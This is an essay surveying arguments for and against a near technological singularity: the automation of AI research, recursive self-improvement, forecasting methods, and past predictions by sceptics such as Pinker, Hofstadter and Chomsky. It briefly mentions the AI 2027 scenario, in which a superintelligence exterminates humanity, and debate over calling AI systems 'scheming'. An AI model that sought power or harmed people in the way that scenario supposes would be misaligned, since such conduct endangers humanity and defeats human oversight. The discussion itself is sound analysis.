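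Claude did much better when people had already chosen the problem. In one AI safety project, a group of Claude agents had to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent a week on the problem and closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% of the gap after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. Their method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

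It is also hard to tell how much this speeds up AI progress as a whole. Anthropic estimated in the spring that doubling the overall pace of progress would require AI assistance to raise productivity roughly ten times as much as it had so far. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that making the staff's work about five times as fast would be enough. The two figures imply very different distances to a major acceleration, and they differ mostly because of disagreement over how much computing power limits research.

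One sign of acceleration would be a lasting rise in the rate at which models improve. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines the scores of Anthropic's models on a general index of capability. Around the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, these scores rose 1.9 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the faster trend is taken to begin. But Anthropic may simply have trained a larger model, which would raise the scores without any help from automated research.

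### Claims that the singularity has begun

Several industry leaders have nevertheless announced that the singularity has started or is about to. In his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), OpenAI head Sam Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Like Elon Musk, he borrowed the black-hole image of Vinge's school. But his essay is closer to the accelerating-change school, because it describes a gradual process in which each new wonder soon becomes routine.

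Recursive self-improvement is the feedback that matters for an intelligence explosion. Altman called the use of AI in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", and acknowledged that this was different from a system that updates its own code with complete autonomy. Recursive self-improvement has certainly begun in the weak sense that AI helps people make better AI. But better computers have also helped engineers design better computers for decades without producing a singularity.

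Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is more cautious in the June essay he wrote with Favaro. They define recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and write, "We are not there yet". They consider a slowdown possible but unlikely, and expect AI development to become substantially automated while people continue to set its direction. The investor Ben Horowitz is more sceptical. According to EconoTimes, he said in October that four conditions for models to build improved successors had not been met.

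A singularity, as defined here, has not begun, because people still choose the goals of AI research and correct the systems that carry it out. Chan, Clark and colleagues likewise conclude that the gains from automation are not yet large enough to trigger an intelligence explosion, but they add that the newest systems are probably getting close to that level.

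## Arguments that superintelligence is possible but remote

Many sceptics accept that people could build a superintelligence and dispute only when. How much a delay weakens the case for a singularity depends on the timetable that case assumes. Chalmers allowed centuries for human-level AI and decades for each step after it, so superintelligence in 2250 would still fit his argument. It would contradict Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity by 2045 and the belief of many AI developers that superintelligence is a few years away. An argument that superintelligence is remote should therefore give some idea of how remote, but few sceptics offer a number.

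### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves (2011), in *The Singularity Isn’t Near*, replied directly to Kurzweil. Paul Allen was a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves was a computer scientist who worked with him. They supposed that a singularity might happen one day but thought it would be "a very long time coming". The research group AI Impacts, in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, sets out their reasoning roughly as follows:

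1. Human-level AI requires the right software as well as fast hardware.
2. People could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, by copying a brain, or by building something equivalent from scratch.
3. Brain science would have to speed up enormously to provide a detailed understanding by 2045, and it shows no sign of doing so.
4. Copying a brain also requires knowledge of how its parts behave, which a scan does not supply.
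5. AI research is far from building an equivalent from scratch, and it does not improve at a reliable exponential rate.

Allen and Greaves supported the last three steps with what they called the complexity brake. As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to describe it, so each advance is harder than the last. Major breakthroughs also come unpredictably. They pointed out that even a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because one would also have to know how the parts work together.

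Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained a week later that Allen and Greaves had cited only a 2001 essay of his and ignored the arguments in his 2005 book. He mainly argued that the brain's design is much simpler than its wiring. The human genome contains about 800 million bytes, which he reckoned would compress to about 50 million, and only half of those concern the brain. Many computer programs are larger. Allen and Greaves had suggested that evolution and experience refined every circuit individually. Kurzweil replied that the genome is too small to specify that much detail, so much of the brain must consist of repeated patterns.

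This is a good argument against the idea that engineers would have to design every connection separately. It is a weaker argument about timing, because a short description can be very hard to understand. The genome also depends on the machinery of a living cell, which the 50 million bytes do not describe.

AI Impacts judged that Allen and Greaves gave too little evidence about rates of progress for anyone to evaluate their conclusion. They have been right so far about two of the three routes, since neuroscientists still have no detailed account of human thought and nobody has emulated a human brain. But the image-recognition breakthrough of 2012 came less than a year after their essay, and the third route has since taken AI further than they expected, without anyone needing to simulate a brain.

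The complexity brake slows people trying to explain a system, but machine learning can produce a system that works before anyone has explained it. If no singularity arrives by 2045, slow progress in brain science is unlikely to be the main reason.

Igor Aleksander's demand for a complete psychology, which Chalmers rejected, is now weaker for the same reason. Aleksander also thought that human-level AI was far off, given the state of AI at the time. Chalmers answered that this distance cast doubt on predictions of human-level AI within years, and perhaps within decades, but not on his own claim that it would arrive within centuries. AI has since advanced so much that the remaining distance is no longer strong evidence against human-level AI within decades.

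The first step of Allen and Greaves's argument is harder to dispute. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot made the same point in *Software Immortals* (2012), criticising predictions based solely on growth in computing power. Moore's law concerns chips, and a computer with chips twice as fast is not necessarily twice as intelligent. More computing power has made neural networks more capable, but only because researchers had already found network designs and training methods that could use it.

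### Hanson's extrapolation

The economist Robin Hanson, a former AI researcher, tried to estimate how long human-level AI would take. For *AI Progress Estimate*, which he began in 2012 and added to until 2017, he asked experts how far their own branch of AI had come in 20 years, as a share of the distance from its starting point to human-level ability. His own estimate was 5–10%, with no noticeable acceleration, and most of the experts gave figures in or below that range. He concluded that human-level AI was at least a century away at current rates, and maybe a great many centuries.

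If a field covers a fraction f of the distance in T years and its pace never changes, it needs another T/f − T years. For 5% in 20 years, that is 400 − 20, or 380 years. The table applies this formula to some of the answers, which AI Impacts collected in *Hanson AI Expert Survey*.

| Subfield and year of answer | Expert | Progress in 20 years | Years left at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning, 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | 5% | 380 |
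| Knowledge representation, 2012 | Murray Shanahan | 10% | 180 |
| Natural language processing, 2013 | Claire Cardie | 20% | 80 |
| Constraint satisfaction, 2013 | Boi Faltings | Passed human level long before | 0 |
| Robotic grasping, 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
| Language, 2016 | Henry Kautz | 10% | 180 |
| Human-understandable explanation, 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 |

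In *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, AI Impacts calculated a median of 372 years from 2020 until HLAI, based on the answers of Hanson's experts. The same method gave only 36 years for 107 answers from a larger survey of machine learning researchers in 2016. Hanson suggested that the difference was due to experience, since he had asked only people with at least 20 years in their field. In the 2016 survey, the answers of the eight such people implied 142 years, while those of people with less than ten years' experience implied 24. Newer researchers may overrate the progress they have seen, or progress may have sped up, in which case veterans were averaging recent advances with earlier, slower years. Two-thirds of those in the 2016 survey thought progress in their subfields was accelerating.

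The method also assumes that equal shares of the distance take equal amounts of time, which can be badly wrong when the underlying quantity grows exponentially. Suppose a capacity doubles every year and has to grow a millionfold. It reaches a tenth of its target after 16.6 years. Hanson's formula would then predict another 149 years, but the capacity needs only 3.3 more.

Computing power grew exponentially over the 20 years Hanson asked about, increasing roughly a thousandfold. If every further 20 years of progress needed another thousandfold increase, 372 years of progress would require growth by a factor of about 10^56. Even if computers used only the minimum energy allowed by Landauer's principle, that much computation would take more energy than the Earth has received from the Sun in its entire history. So the extrapolation cannot describe AI research continuing as it did over those 20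 years. A sceptic could reasonably argue that progress will slow when computing power stops growing so fast, but that argument does not lead to an estimate of 372 years.

Progress since then counts against the extrapolation in at least one important subfield, language processing. At Cardie's pace, it would have reached human level in about 2093, and at Kautz's in about 2196, but today's language models already outperform most people at most well-defined written tasks. The most impressive demonstration Hanson saw at a 2012 conference was a program that described short videos in sentences. Human judges rated 26.7% of its sentences true and 7.9% relevant to what mattered in the video. AI models now do this far better. Kautz had noticed the acceleration in language processing by 2016.

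Hanson asked experts about each field as people had conceived it 20 years earlier, because researchers can otherwise redefine a field around its successes. One success does not show that his other experts were wrong, and a field such as robotic grasping may have moved more slowly than language. However, his method treats progress in each subfield as separate, and large neural networks have advanced many subfields at once.

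Hanson accepted that superintelligence would come eventually, but told Chalmers that this conclusion was too weak to be interesting, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would produce superintelligence without AI. Chalmers replied that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, or 90 points in 300 years. He said this might produce greater-than-human intelligence by present standards, but nothing as far above people as people are above mice.

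### Whether an early date is a matter of faith

Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues argued that the belief in a singularity is a kind of faith. Their full argument is in a 2012 book chapter by Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello. They compare the singularity to the miracles of Christianity, in that it would be very important, nobody has seen it, and it lies outside the recent past and the immediate future. They define the near future generously as anything under a century, and distinguish three grounds for believing in such an event:

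- **Rationalism** requires a valid deductive argument from premises that are at least probable.
- **Empiricism** requires direct perception of the event or beings in question, perhaps with some deduction added.
- **Fideism** permits belief with little or no evidence.

They conclude that people who believe in a singularity within a century are fideists. They do not conclude that it will not happen.

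They argue against the rationalist route mainly on the ground that Chalmers's first premise is not certain, because people might belong to a higher computational class than AI. That is correct, but it defeats only what they call strong rationalism, which requires premises that are certain. Weak rationalism, as they define it, requires only probable ones. To show that the premise is not even probable, they would need evidence that people do belong to a higher class, which the Gödelian arguments do not provide.

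The empiricist standard is even stricter, since nobody can perceive an invention before it exists. In 1961, engineers who expected a person to walk on the Moon within a decade had good reasons, including working rockets and well-tested physics, but those reasons would not have met the standard because nobody had yet seen it happen. In a commentary printed with the chapter, Vernor Vinge replied that pure rationalism is of little use outside mathematics. He thought people planning for an uncertain future should consider several scenarios and watch for signs of which one is coming true.

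Some of those signs have appeared. One that Bringsjord and his colleagues proposed was a machine that could write a program from a mathematical description of a simple function. Vinge expected that to be feasible with the computers of 2012, and AI models now do it routinely. In the 2011 summary of their argument, Bringsjord and Bringsjord wrote that observable facts counted against the singularity, such as the fact that a bright toddler easily outdid any machine at conversation. By the same reasoning, machines that converse fluently should count in its favour.

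It is fair to accuse people of faith if they hold to a particular date whatever happens. The accusation does not apply to Chalmers, who gives a range of centuries, which the chapter sets aside as too long to consider. It also applies less every year to people who base their forecasts on measured progress.

### Mitchell's four fallacies

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has offered a more useful explanation of why predictions fail. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, observed that AI has alternated since the 1950s between periods of optimism and periods of disappointment. She blamed this partly on how little people understand intelligence, and described four mistaken assumptions:

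1. Progress on a narrow task is progress towards general intelligence. This is close to the first-step fallacy that Dreyfus described.
2. Tasks that are easy for people are easy for machines, and tasks that are hard for people are hard for machines. People find Go very difficult, but charades, which children can play, is harder for a computer.
3. Words such as "read" and "understand" describe what a program does. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, a 2021 workshop report on a talk by Mitchell, gives the example of a program that extracts information from texts. If people say that it is reading, they may assume that it does what human readers do.
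4. Intelligence is all in the brain, so a machine could have it without a body or a social environment.

These are good reasons to distrust confident forecasts, and the second assumption still misleads people. Machines have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, while physical skills have come much more slowly. But the same assumption can also mislead sceptics. If what is hard for people is a poor guide to what is hard for machines, then a model that fails at something a child can do may still be close to automating AI research, most of which is done at a computer.

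The first assumption is now less clearly mistaken, since language models trained on the narrow task of predicting text have developed broad abilities. That doesn't guarantee that further progress of this kind will lead to superintelligence.

In 2021, Mitchell listed self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions as technologies that had proved harder to develop than people expected. Conversational AI became a mass product less than two years later, and driverless taxis now carry passengers through busy cities. Mitchell was right that both were taking longer than early advocates had promised, but they arrived sooner than a reader at the time might have guessed.

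Mitchell restated her views in March 2026 in an interview with Riley, *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*. She said that the speed of AI's take-off had surprised her in many ways. She still objected to calling AI systems "devious" or "scheming", which is an example of her third fallacy. She was agnostic about whether intelligence needs a body, saying only that having one makes learning more efficient. Her main doubt was about how AI copes with unfamiliar situations. She thinks this requires models of the world and the ability to draw analogies, and she did not believe that language models yet had that capacity.

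The mathematical discoveries of the following months are some evidence against her claim, since nobody could have supplied the answers in advance. They are weaker evidence that machines can produce new ideas in fields where they cannot check their work as easily.

### Parts that present systems may lack

If current AI lacks something essential, the arrival of superintelligence depends on how long researchers take to find it. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) that nobody knows how to create superintelligent machines or even whether they are possible. If they are possible, he thinks they are "many, many key technical innovations away", and that enlarging language models will not be nearly enough. He dismisses recursive self-improvement as an old trope that lets futurists avoid discussing technical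 details.

Newport doesn't name any of the missing innovations, which makes his claim hard to test. He is right that the idea of recursive self-improvement is old, but there are now measurements of it. The philosopher Dan Williams, in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), cites a METR assessment that found Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at nearly twice their previous rate. METR thought AI itself was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration.

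The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that neural networks need to work with explicit symbols and rules. A network that has learned multiplication from examples may fail on numbers longer than those it has seen, whereas a rule for multiplication works on numbers of any length. Marcus also wants systems to have more built-in knowledge and better internal models of the situations they reason about.

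Current systems now have much of the first part. A language model can write a program to do a calculation, run it and use the result, and it can submit a proof to a proof checker that accepts only valid steps. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim say in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) that, because of such abilities, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra are no longer purely statistical language models. Marcus can fairly claim that developers have moved towards the hybrid he recommended, but the speed of that move suggests that a missing part need not mean a long delay.

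Yann LeCun's main candidate for what current AI lacks is a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen if the system takes a given action. He argues that text is a poor source for learning one, because most of what people and animals know about the physical world comes from seeing it and acting in it. He has proposed a design called JEPA, which learns to predict the important features of a scene instead of every detail, and he left Meta to develop this approach at a new company.

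It is unclear how far language models already have world models. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The model never saw a board, yet its internal activity kept track of which player's disc was on each square, and when the researchers altered this record, the moves it predicted changed to match. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on taxi routes in New York. It learned to give directions that were nearly always valid, but the street map implied by its answers included roads that do not exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell to 67%. These experiments show that prediction can produce a good world model or a bad one. Both models were small and trained for a single purpose, so the results do not show which kind the largest models have.

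LeCun also thinks that language models are bad at planning, partly because their errors accumulate. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model can never recover, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

(1 − e)^n

With an error rate of one in a thousand per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that models cannot recover from errors, which is no longer realistic. Current systems test their programs, notice contradictions and go back to correct earlier steps. METR measures the longest software tasks that AI systems complete half the time, by how long a skilled person would take to do them. Williams reports that this length has doubled about every seven months since 2019. Since 2024 it has doubled every three to four months,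 which is an eightfold to sixteenfold increase each year. Software tasks are easier to check than most, so errors may still accumulate in longer projects where nothing reveals them.

LeCun adds lasting memory to the list. Current systems can partly make up for its absence by saving notes and searching them later. But a person who spends a year in a job changes in ways that are hard to write down, and a file of notes does not obviously capture those changes.

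### Whether a model can improve itself by training on its own output

Zenil and colleagues examine a different gap, between producing something new and knowing that it is better. Developers can train a language model's successor on the unlimited text the model can write. A successor that learns only to reproduce this text perfectly will be the same as its predecessor, while one that learns imperfectly will be different, but nothing ensures that it will be better. Repeating this process many times can lead to model collapse, in which models lose rare information and exaggerate their own errors.

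Outside data can correct the drift. Let Q_t be the distribution of outputs from the model of generation t, and let P be a reference distribution from the outside world. If each new generation mixes in a share α_t of outside data, then

Q_(t+1) = (1 − α_t) Q_t + α_t P

and the fraction of the original discrepancy that remains after t generations is

β_t = (1 − α_0)(1 − α_1) … (1 − α_(t−1))

Without outside data, the whole discrepancy remains however many generations pass. If outside data makes up 10% of the data in every generation, 12% of the discrepancy remains after 20 generations. The discrepancy can mostly disappear even if the share of outside data shrinks towards zero. If that share is a half in the first generation, a third in the second, a quarter in the third and so on, only 1% of the discrepancy remains after 99 generations, although the last of them used 1% outside data.

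Zenil and colleagues therefore argue that a self-improving system needs some standard independent of its own outputs, such as an experiment, a proof checker or a measured engineering result, but need not always take a fixed share of its data from outside. They call the missing ability "symbolic model synthesis", meaning building explicit programs, equations or causal models and testing them. A neural network that does this would qualify, even without a separate symbolic component.

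They also tested whether language models approximate Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. They gave 26 models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, sequences of digits from short programs, and compared them with a simple rule that predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far. A model is one bit behind the rule when it gives the actual sequence half as much probability as the rule does. A predictor that gave the rule a tenth of its total weight could never fall more than log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits behind it. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind and the median model was 36.5 bits behind.

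This is good evidence that those models do not approximate the ideal predictor. But excellent scientists do not predict digits by weighing every possible program either. The models were also much smaller than the leading ones.

The argument about self-training matters more for the singularity, and it is a sound objection to the idea that a model could become superintelligent just by studying its own writing. But in AI research, a new model can be checked against more than its own output. A researcher, human or artificial, can train the model and measure how well it predicts unseen text, passes software tests or proves theorems. According to the paper's subtitle, self-improvement and singularity are not near "without symbolic model synthesis", and according to its abstract, the leading systems now include some. Many important abilities, such as good judgement about which research to pursue,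 are still hard to measure, and self-improvement may be slower where the tests are poor.

### Whether ignorance of the method makes it remote

In a 2026 video clip, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argued that there is no rational basis for concern about AI becoming more intelligent than people. She said that predictions that this will happen by 2030 rely on recursive self-improvement, but that nobody can say what operations a machine would have to carry out to build a more intelligent one. If people knew, she argued, they would already have built it. She concluded that the idea is "purely speculative".

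The mathematician Olle Häggström replied to Hattiangadi in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (2026). His main objection is that Hattiangadi's argument relies on only one fact about AI, that the technology does not exist yet. The same argument would therefore justify dismissing every future technology, along with economists' growth forecasts, which depend on inventions that nobody has made.

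Häggström illustrates this with nuclear energy. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In 1939, before anyone had built a reactor or a bomb, Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons. Häggström says that by Hattiangadi's reasoning, their warning would have had no rational basis.

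The example refutes the claim that people can ignore a technology until they know how to build it, but it doesn't show that unknown methods usually arrive soon. Szilard was unusually quick, and his idea became practical only because other scientists discovered in late 1938 that uranium atoms split. By contrast, physicists have worked on fusion reactors since the 1950s, and no commercial power station uses one yet. Allen and Greaves mentioned fusion as a field with irregular progress. If nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, that is a reason to be very uncertain about when it will arrive, and predicting a late date needs evidence as much as predicting an early one does.

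Hattiangadi also underestimates what people can build without knowing the details in advance. The developers of AlphaGo Zero, for example, designed a process that found winning moves they could not have written down. AI systems that improve AI would use ordinary operations such as writing code, running experiments and keeping the changes that help. Whether these operations would lead to superintelligence is uncertain, but nobody has to specify the final design before starting.

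### Doubts about speed and scale

Williams defends a middle position that he calls responsible AI scepticism. Its supporters accept that AI is improving quickly and that a machine could in principle replicate everything in the human mind. They doubt three predictions about the next few years: that AI will automate most of AI research and greatly accelerate it, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person at virtually every cognitive task, and that those systems will then transform the world almost immediately. He counts Pinker among these sceptics.

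One of his reasons resembles Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence. Such a transformation would be the largest and fastest in history, so people should start by doubting it. This is a sensible starting point for a prediction about 2030. It is much less useful for one about 2080, because slower change over a longer period would be less unusual, and people should revise any starting point as they get new evidence.

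Williams concedes that none of the sceptical arguments he knows of is decisive. He thinks they show, at most, that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and its effects more gradual than enthusiasts expect. A sceptic who makes the strongest of these arguments does not dispute where AI is heading, but might expect superintelligence to take 30 years instead of three. That would give people far more time to prepare, though 30 years is still much sooner than the centuries Hanson calculated.

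## What cognitive scientists and psychologists predicted, and what AI then did

Many of the cognitive scientists and psychologists who doubt that superintelligence is possible or near have also made predictions about AI, some of which can now be checked. A series of failed predictions is a reason to give less weight to the forecaster's confidence, though it does not refute the forecaster's arguments.

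### The 2008 poll

In a June 2008 special report, the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* asked well-known technologists and scientists when the singularity would occur. Steven Pinker answered "Never, ever". He added that there was "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity", and compared it to the domed cities and jet-packs that people had promised when he was a child. Douglas Hofstadter, who builds computer models of human thought, said it might happen someday but doubted that it would in the next couple of centuries.

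The other answers were divided. Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named, did not expect a singularity for a long time, if ever, and admitted that he did not know why he felt that way. Jeff Hawkins expected machines to become more intelligent than people, perhaps soon, but did not expect runaway growth. The mathematical modeller John Casti thought the idea of a singularity was scientifically sound and questioned only the timing.

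No singularity has happened, which is consistent with Pinker's answer, but no particular date can confirm a prediction of "never". Two articles in the same issue made claims that were easier to test. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi proposed testing whether a machine is conscious by asking it for a concise description of a picture, which should capture the gist of the scene and how the objects in it relate to one another. They wrote that no program came close to doing this, but AI models now do it routinely. Tononi still denies that AI is conscious, which implies that the test was not a good one.

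The roboticist Rodney Brooks listed four abilities that a true general intelligence would need:

- the object recognition of a two-year-old
- the language of a four-year-old
- the manual dexterity of a six-year-old
- the social understanding of an eight-year-old

Brooks said that building a machine with all four abilities might take 10 years or 100. Eighteen years later, AI models far exceed a four-year-old in language and can recognise many more kinds of object than a two-year-old. Manual dexterity has improved much more slowly. Brooks's list was a better guide than Pinker's answer because it allowed for progress in some abilities but not others.

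### The 2012 commentators

Researchers who study the mind disagreed about the singularity in their commentaries on Chalmers's article. By Chalmers's count, four of the 26 commentaries endorsed the claim that a singularity was likely, and about eleven more were sympathetic. Three were mildly sceptical, and about seven rejected the claim.

Susan Blackmore, the only psychologist among the commentators, was sympathetic, although she wrote mainly about personal identity. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn were among the seven who rejected the singularity. Six of the eight AI researchers were sympathetic or convinced, while Igor Aleksander and Drew McDermott were not. These numbers fit the impression that people who build AI are more confident than people who study minds, but the second group had only three members, far too few to establish it.

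Daniel Dennett, one of the mild sceptics, complained that measures of intelligence are human-centred. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so a machine that scored far above everyone on it would still matter enormously. Dennett also thought people should worry less about the singularity and more about their dependence on the internet. Chalmers answered that even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify having a hundred people think hard about it, and that thousands of others could still think about the internet.

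In a 2019 essay, Dennett wrote that he had always accepted human-level AI as possible in principle but had thought it a negligible practical possibility, because it would cost too much and provide nothing people really needed. He was more concerned that people would give authority to machines that did not understand what they were doing. In 2023, the year before he died, he called for a ban on "counterfeit people", AI systems that pass for human. He also signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

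Margaret Boden, a founder of cognitive science in Britain, wrote in *AI: Its Nature and Future* (2016) that she saw no obstacle in principle to human-level AI but doubted that anyone would achieve it in practice. She also argued that computers would not want to take over, because they have no needs and so nothing matters to them.

Dennett's argument about cost looks weak now. Companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI because they expect general-purpose systems to be worth the money. His worry about machines with too much authority has held up much better, and it applies to AI well below superintelligence.

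### Hofstadter's change of mind

Hofstadter has changed his mind more than any other well-known sceptic. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov.

Hofstadter also disliked the prospect of intelligent machines. Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future* quotes an interview from about the time of the 2008 poll, in which he said he preferred a world where computers are "still very very stupid". He thought Kurzweil's ideas, if they came to pass, would "spell the end of human life".

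In June 2022 Hofstadter published a list of nonsensical questions that he and a colleague had put to GPT-3. Asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, the model answered October 2016. Hofstadter concluded that it had no idea that it had no idea. But Aaronson reported that same month that Hofstadter was terrified of how powerful such systems would become.

A year later Hofstadter explained himself in a podcast interview, which *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* brought to AI researchers' attention. He said he had always thought computers could rival human intelligence in principle, but the goal had seemed too far away to worry about. Now he felt that "human beings are soon going to be eclipsed", and that AI might become as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches. He said he thought about this every day and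 it depressed him.

His main reason was surprise at how the networks work. Hofstadter had long believed that thought depends on loops, in which a system perceives and reacts to its own activity, and he had not expected anything like deep thinking from a network in which signals travel in only one direction. That description is slightly misleading, because each word a language model produces becomes part of the input for the next, which creates a loop through its output. A commenter on the post objected that this loop carries little information, since all the activity inside the network is reduced to a single choice of word. Either way, machines achieved much of intelligence with far less looping than Hofstadter expected.

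Hofstadter still does not admire these systems. In a July 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*, he complained that a text GPT-4 had written in his voice, about why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, was nothing like him. His change of mind adds no new argument for superintelligence, and he offered no measurements. But it is more informative than most testimony because he moved towards a conclusion he hated. Wishful thinking cannot explain that move, though it might explain why he had earlier expected centuries of safety.

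### Pinker's forecasts

Pinker has not changed his view, and Alexander accuses him of having predicted at every stage that AI would not become more intelligent than it already was. Pinker's original statements support only part of this accusation. The table compares the most checkable ones with what happened.

| Date | Pinker's statement | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | AI succeeds only where no stepwise or abstract reasoning is necessary | A fair description of most systems then; AI now proves difficult theorems |
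| June 2022 | Doubts that each larger GPT will avoid the blunders of the last | Later models avoided most of the published blunders and made others |
| June 2022 | Nobody uses GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, except as a demonstration | ChatGPT appeared five months later, and people soon used it for both |
| February 2023 | Doubts that AI will improve exponentially | On some measures, it has |
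| February 2023 | Silly errors will become rarer but will not disappear | Correct so far |
| February 2023 | AI will probably always exceed people in some challenges and not in others | Correct so far, with fewer challenges left |

Pinker made the 2019 statement in his essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, where he described AI as being in the inflationary phase of a hype cycle. In an earlier interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Steven Pinker*, he had said that deep learning systems were "not all that deep" because their strength is extracting statistical regularities.

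The 2022 statement was about simple questions that Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis had used to trip up language models. One asked how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander had predicted that larger models would get such questions right. Pinker wrote, "Perhaps, though I doubt it", because he thought these models had no model of the world, and that enormous amounts of training data could at best compensate for this lack. GPT-4 could add up the trophies, so Alexander was right about the outcome. But Pinker had not ruled it out, and in the same essay he admitted that the networks had already refuted his intuitions.

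Pinker made the 2023 statements in a Harvard Gazette interview, *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* For 25 years he had opened his introductory course by showing that the best AI lacked common sense, and he had feared that ChatGPT would spoil the lecture. He told it that Mabel was alive at 9 a.m. and at 5 p.m. and asked whether she was alive at noon. ChatGPT replied that it had no information about noon. Pinker inferred that it did not grasp that people who die stay dead, since no text it had read made this explicit. Later models answer such questions easily, although they too learned mostly from text. Either some text contained the information or, more plausibly, a large enough network can infer facts that nobody has written down.

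Alexander quotes Pinker's remark in that interview that "I doubt it will improve exponentially", but the sentence continues "but it will improve". Williams reports that the length of the software tasks AI can complete has doubled every few months, so Pinker was wrong about the rate on at least one important measure. Pinker also predicted that nobody would be able to trace where a language model's claims came from. Many systems now search the web and link to the pages they rely on, although they sometimes misreport what those pages contain.

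Pinker's record is therefore better than Alexander suggests. He expected AI to improve and to remain uneven, and it did both. Alexander also chose which of Pinker's statements to discuss, and anyone who has commented on AI for 18 years will have said something that turns out to look wrong. But Pinker's record is still poor on the most important question, how far the existing methods would go, which he repeatedly underestimated.

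In November, Pinker published a long reply examining Alexander's predictions. It begins with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario Alexander co-wrote in which a superintelligence exterminates humanity in 2030. *AI 2027* had named 2027, by then six weeks away, as the most likely single year for advanced AI to arrive, though its authors' median estimates were later. According to Robbins, Pinker calls Alexander's estimate of the chance of extinction one of several "moods with decimal points".

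It is fair to judge both sides by their forecasts. In declining the debate, Pinker wrote that bets should be about verifiable predictions, not about which speaker persuades an audience. *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, has a strong record by that standard. In August 2021, before ChatGPT existed, he wrote an essay predicting what AI would be like each year up to 2026. The interviewer in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) checked the essay and found it "frighteningly accurate". That is evidence about how well he judges the pace of AI, but much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would kill everyone, since nothing in the essay tested that.

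### Whether machines could learn language from text

Some of the boldest claims were about language, a subject on which cognitive scientists could reasonably claim special authority. In the Edge conversation *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions*, Marcus argued that deep learning works less well where data are scarce, and gave natural language as an example. He said that there are infinitely many sentences, that having linguists label examples with their meanings by hand is expensive, and that nobody had a large enough database.

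Marcus was right that nobody could label enough sentences with their meanings to train a network that way. Developers avoided the problem by training networks to predict the next word instead. Any sentence on the internet can be used for this without labeling its meaning, because each prediction can be checked against the word that actually comes next.

In March 2023 the linguist Noam Chomsky was still dismissive of chatbots. He granted that they were marvels of machine learning but saw nothing like a human mind in them (Bove 2023, *Iconic leftist intellectual Noam Chomsky says chatbots are ‘marvels of machine learning’*). He and two co-authors wrote in the *New York Times* that the predictions of such systems "will always be superficial and dubious". They also made the testable claim that these systems learn humanly impossible languages as easily as they learn possible ones. An impossible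 language has rules that no human language follows, such as placing a marker exactly four words after each verb.

Julie Kallini and four colleagues tested Chomsky's claim in 2024. They altered English text in unnatural ways, such as shuffling the words or reversing part of each sentence, and trained small copies of GPT-2 on each version. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered versions. The difference was large for shuffled text and fairly small for text altered by rules that required counting. So the claim was wrong for these models, although they learned a good deal of some languages that children are thought unable to learn.

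Chomsky's claim about superficial predictions has also fared badly in at least one field. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about future events, such as who will win an election. General models like ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems. Researchers still do not know how well AI handles conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Chomsky could reply that he was asking for explanations, and a forecast can be good without explaining anything.

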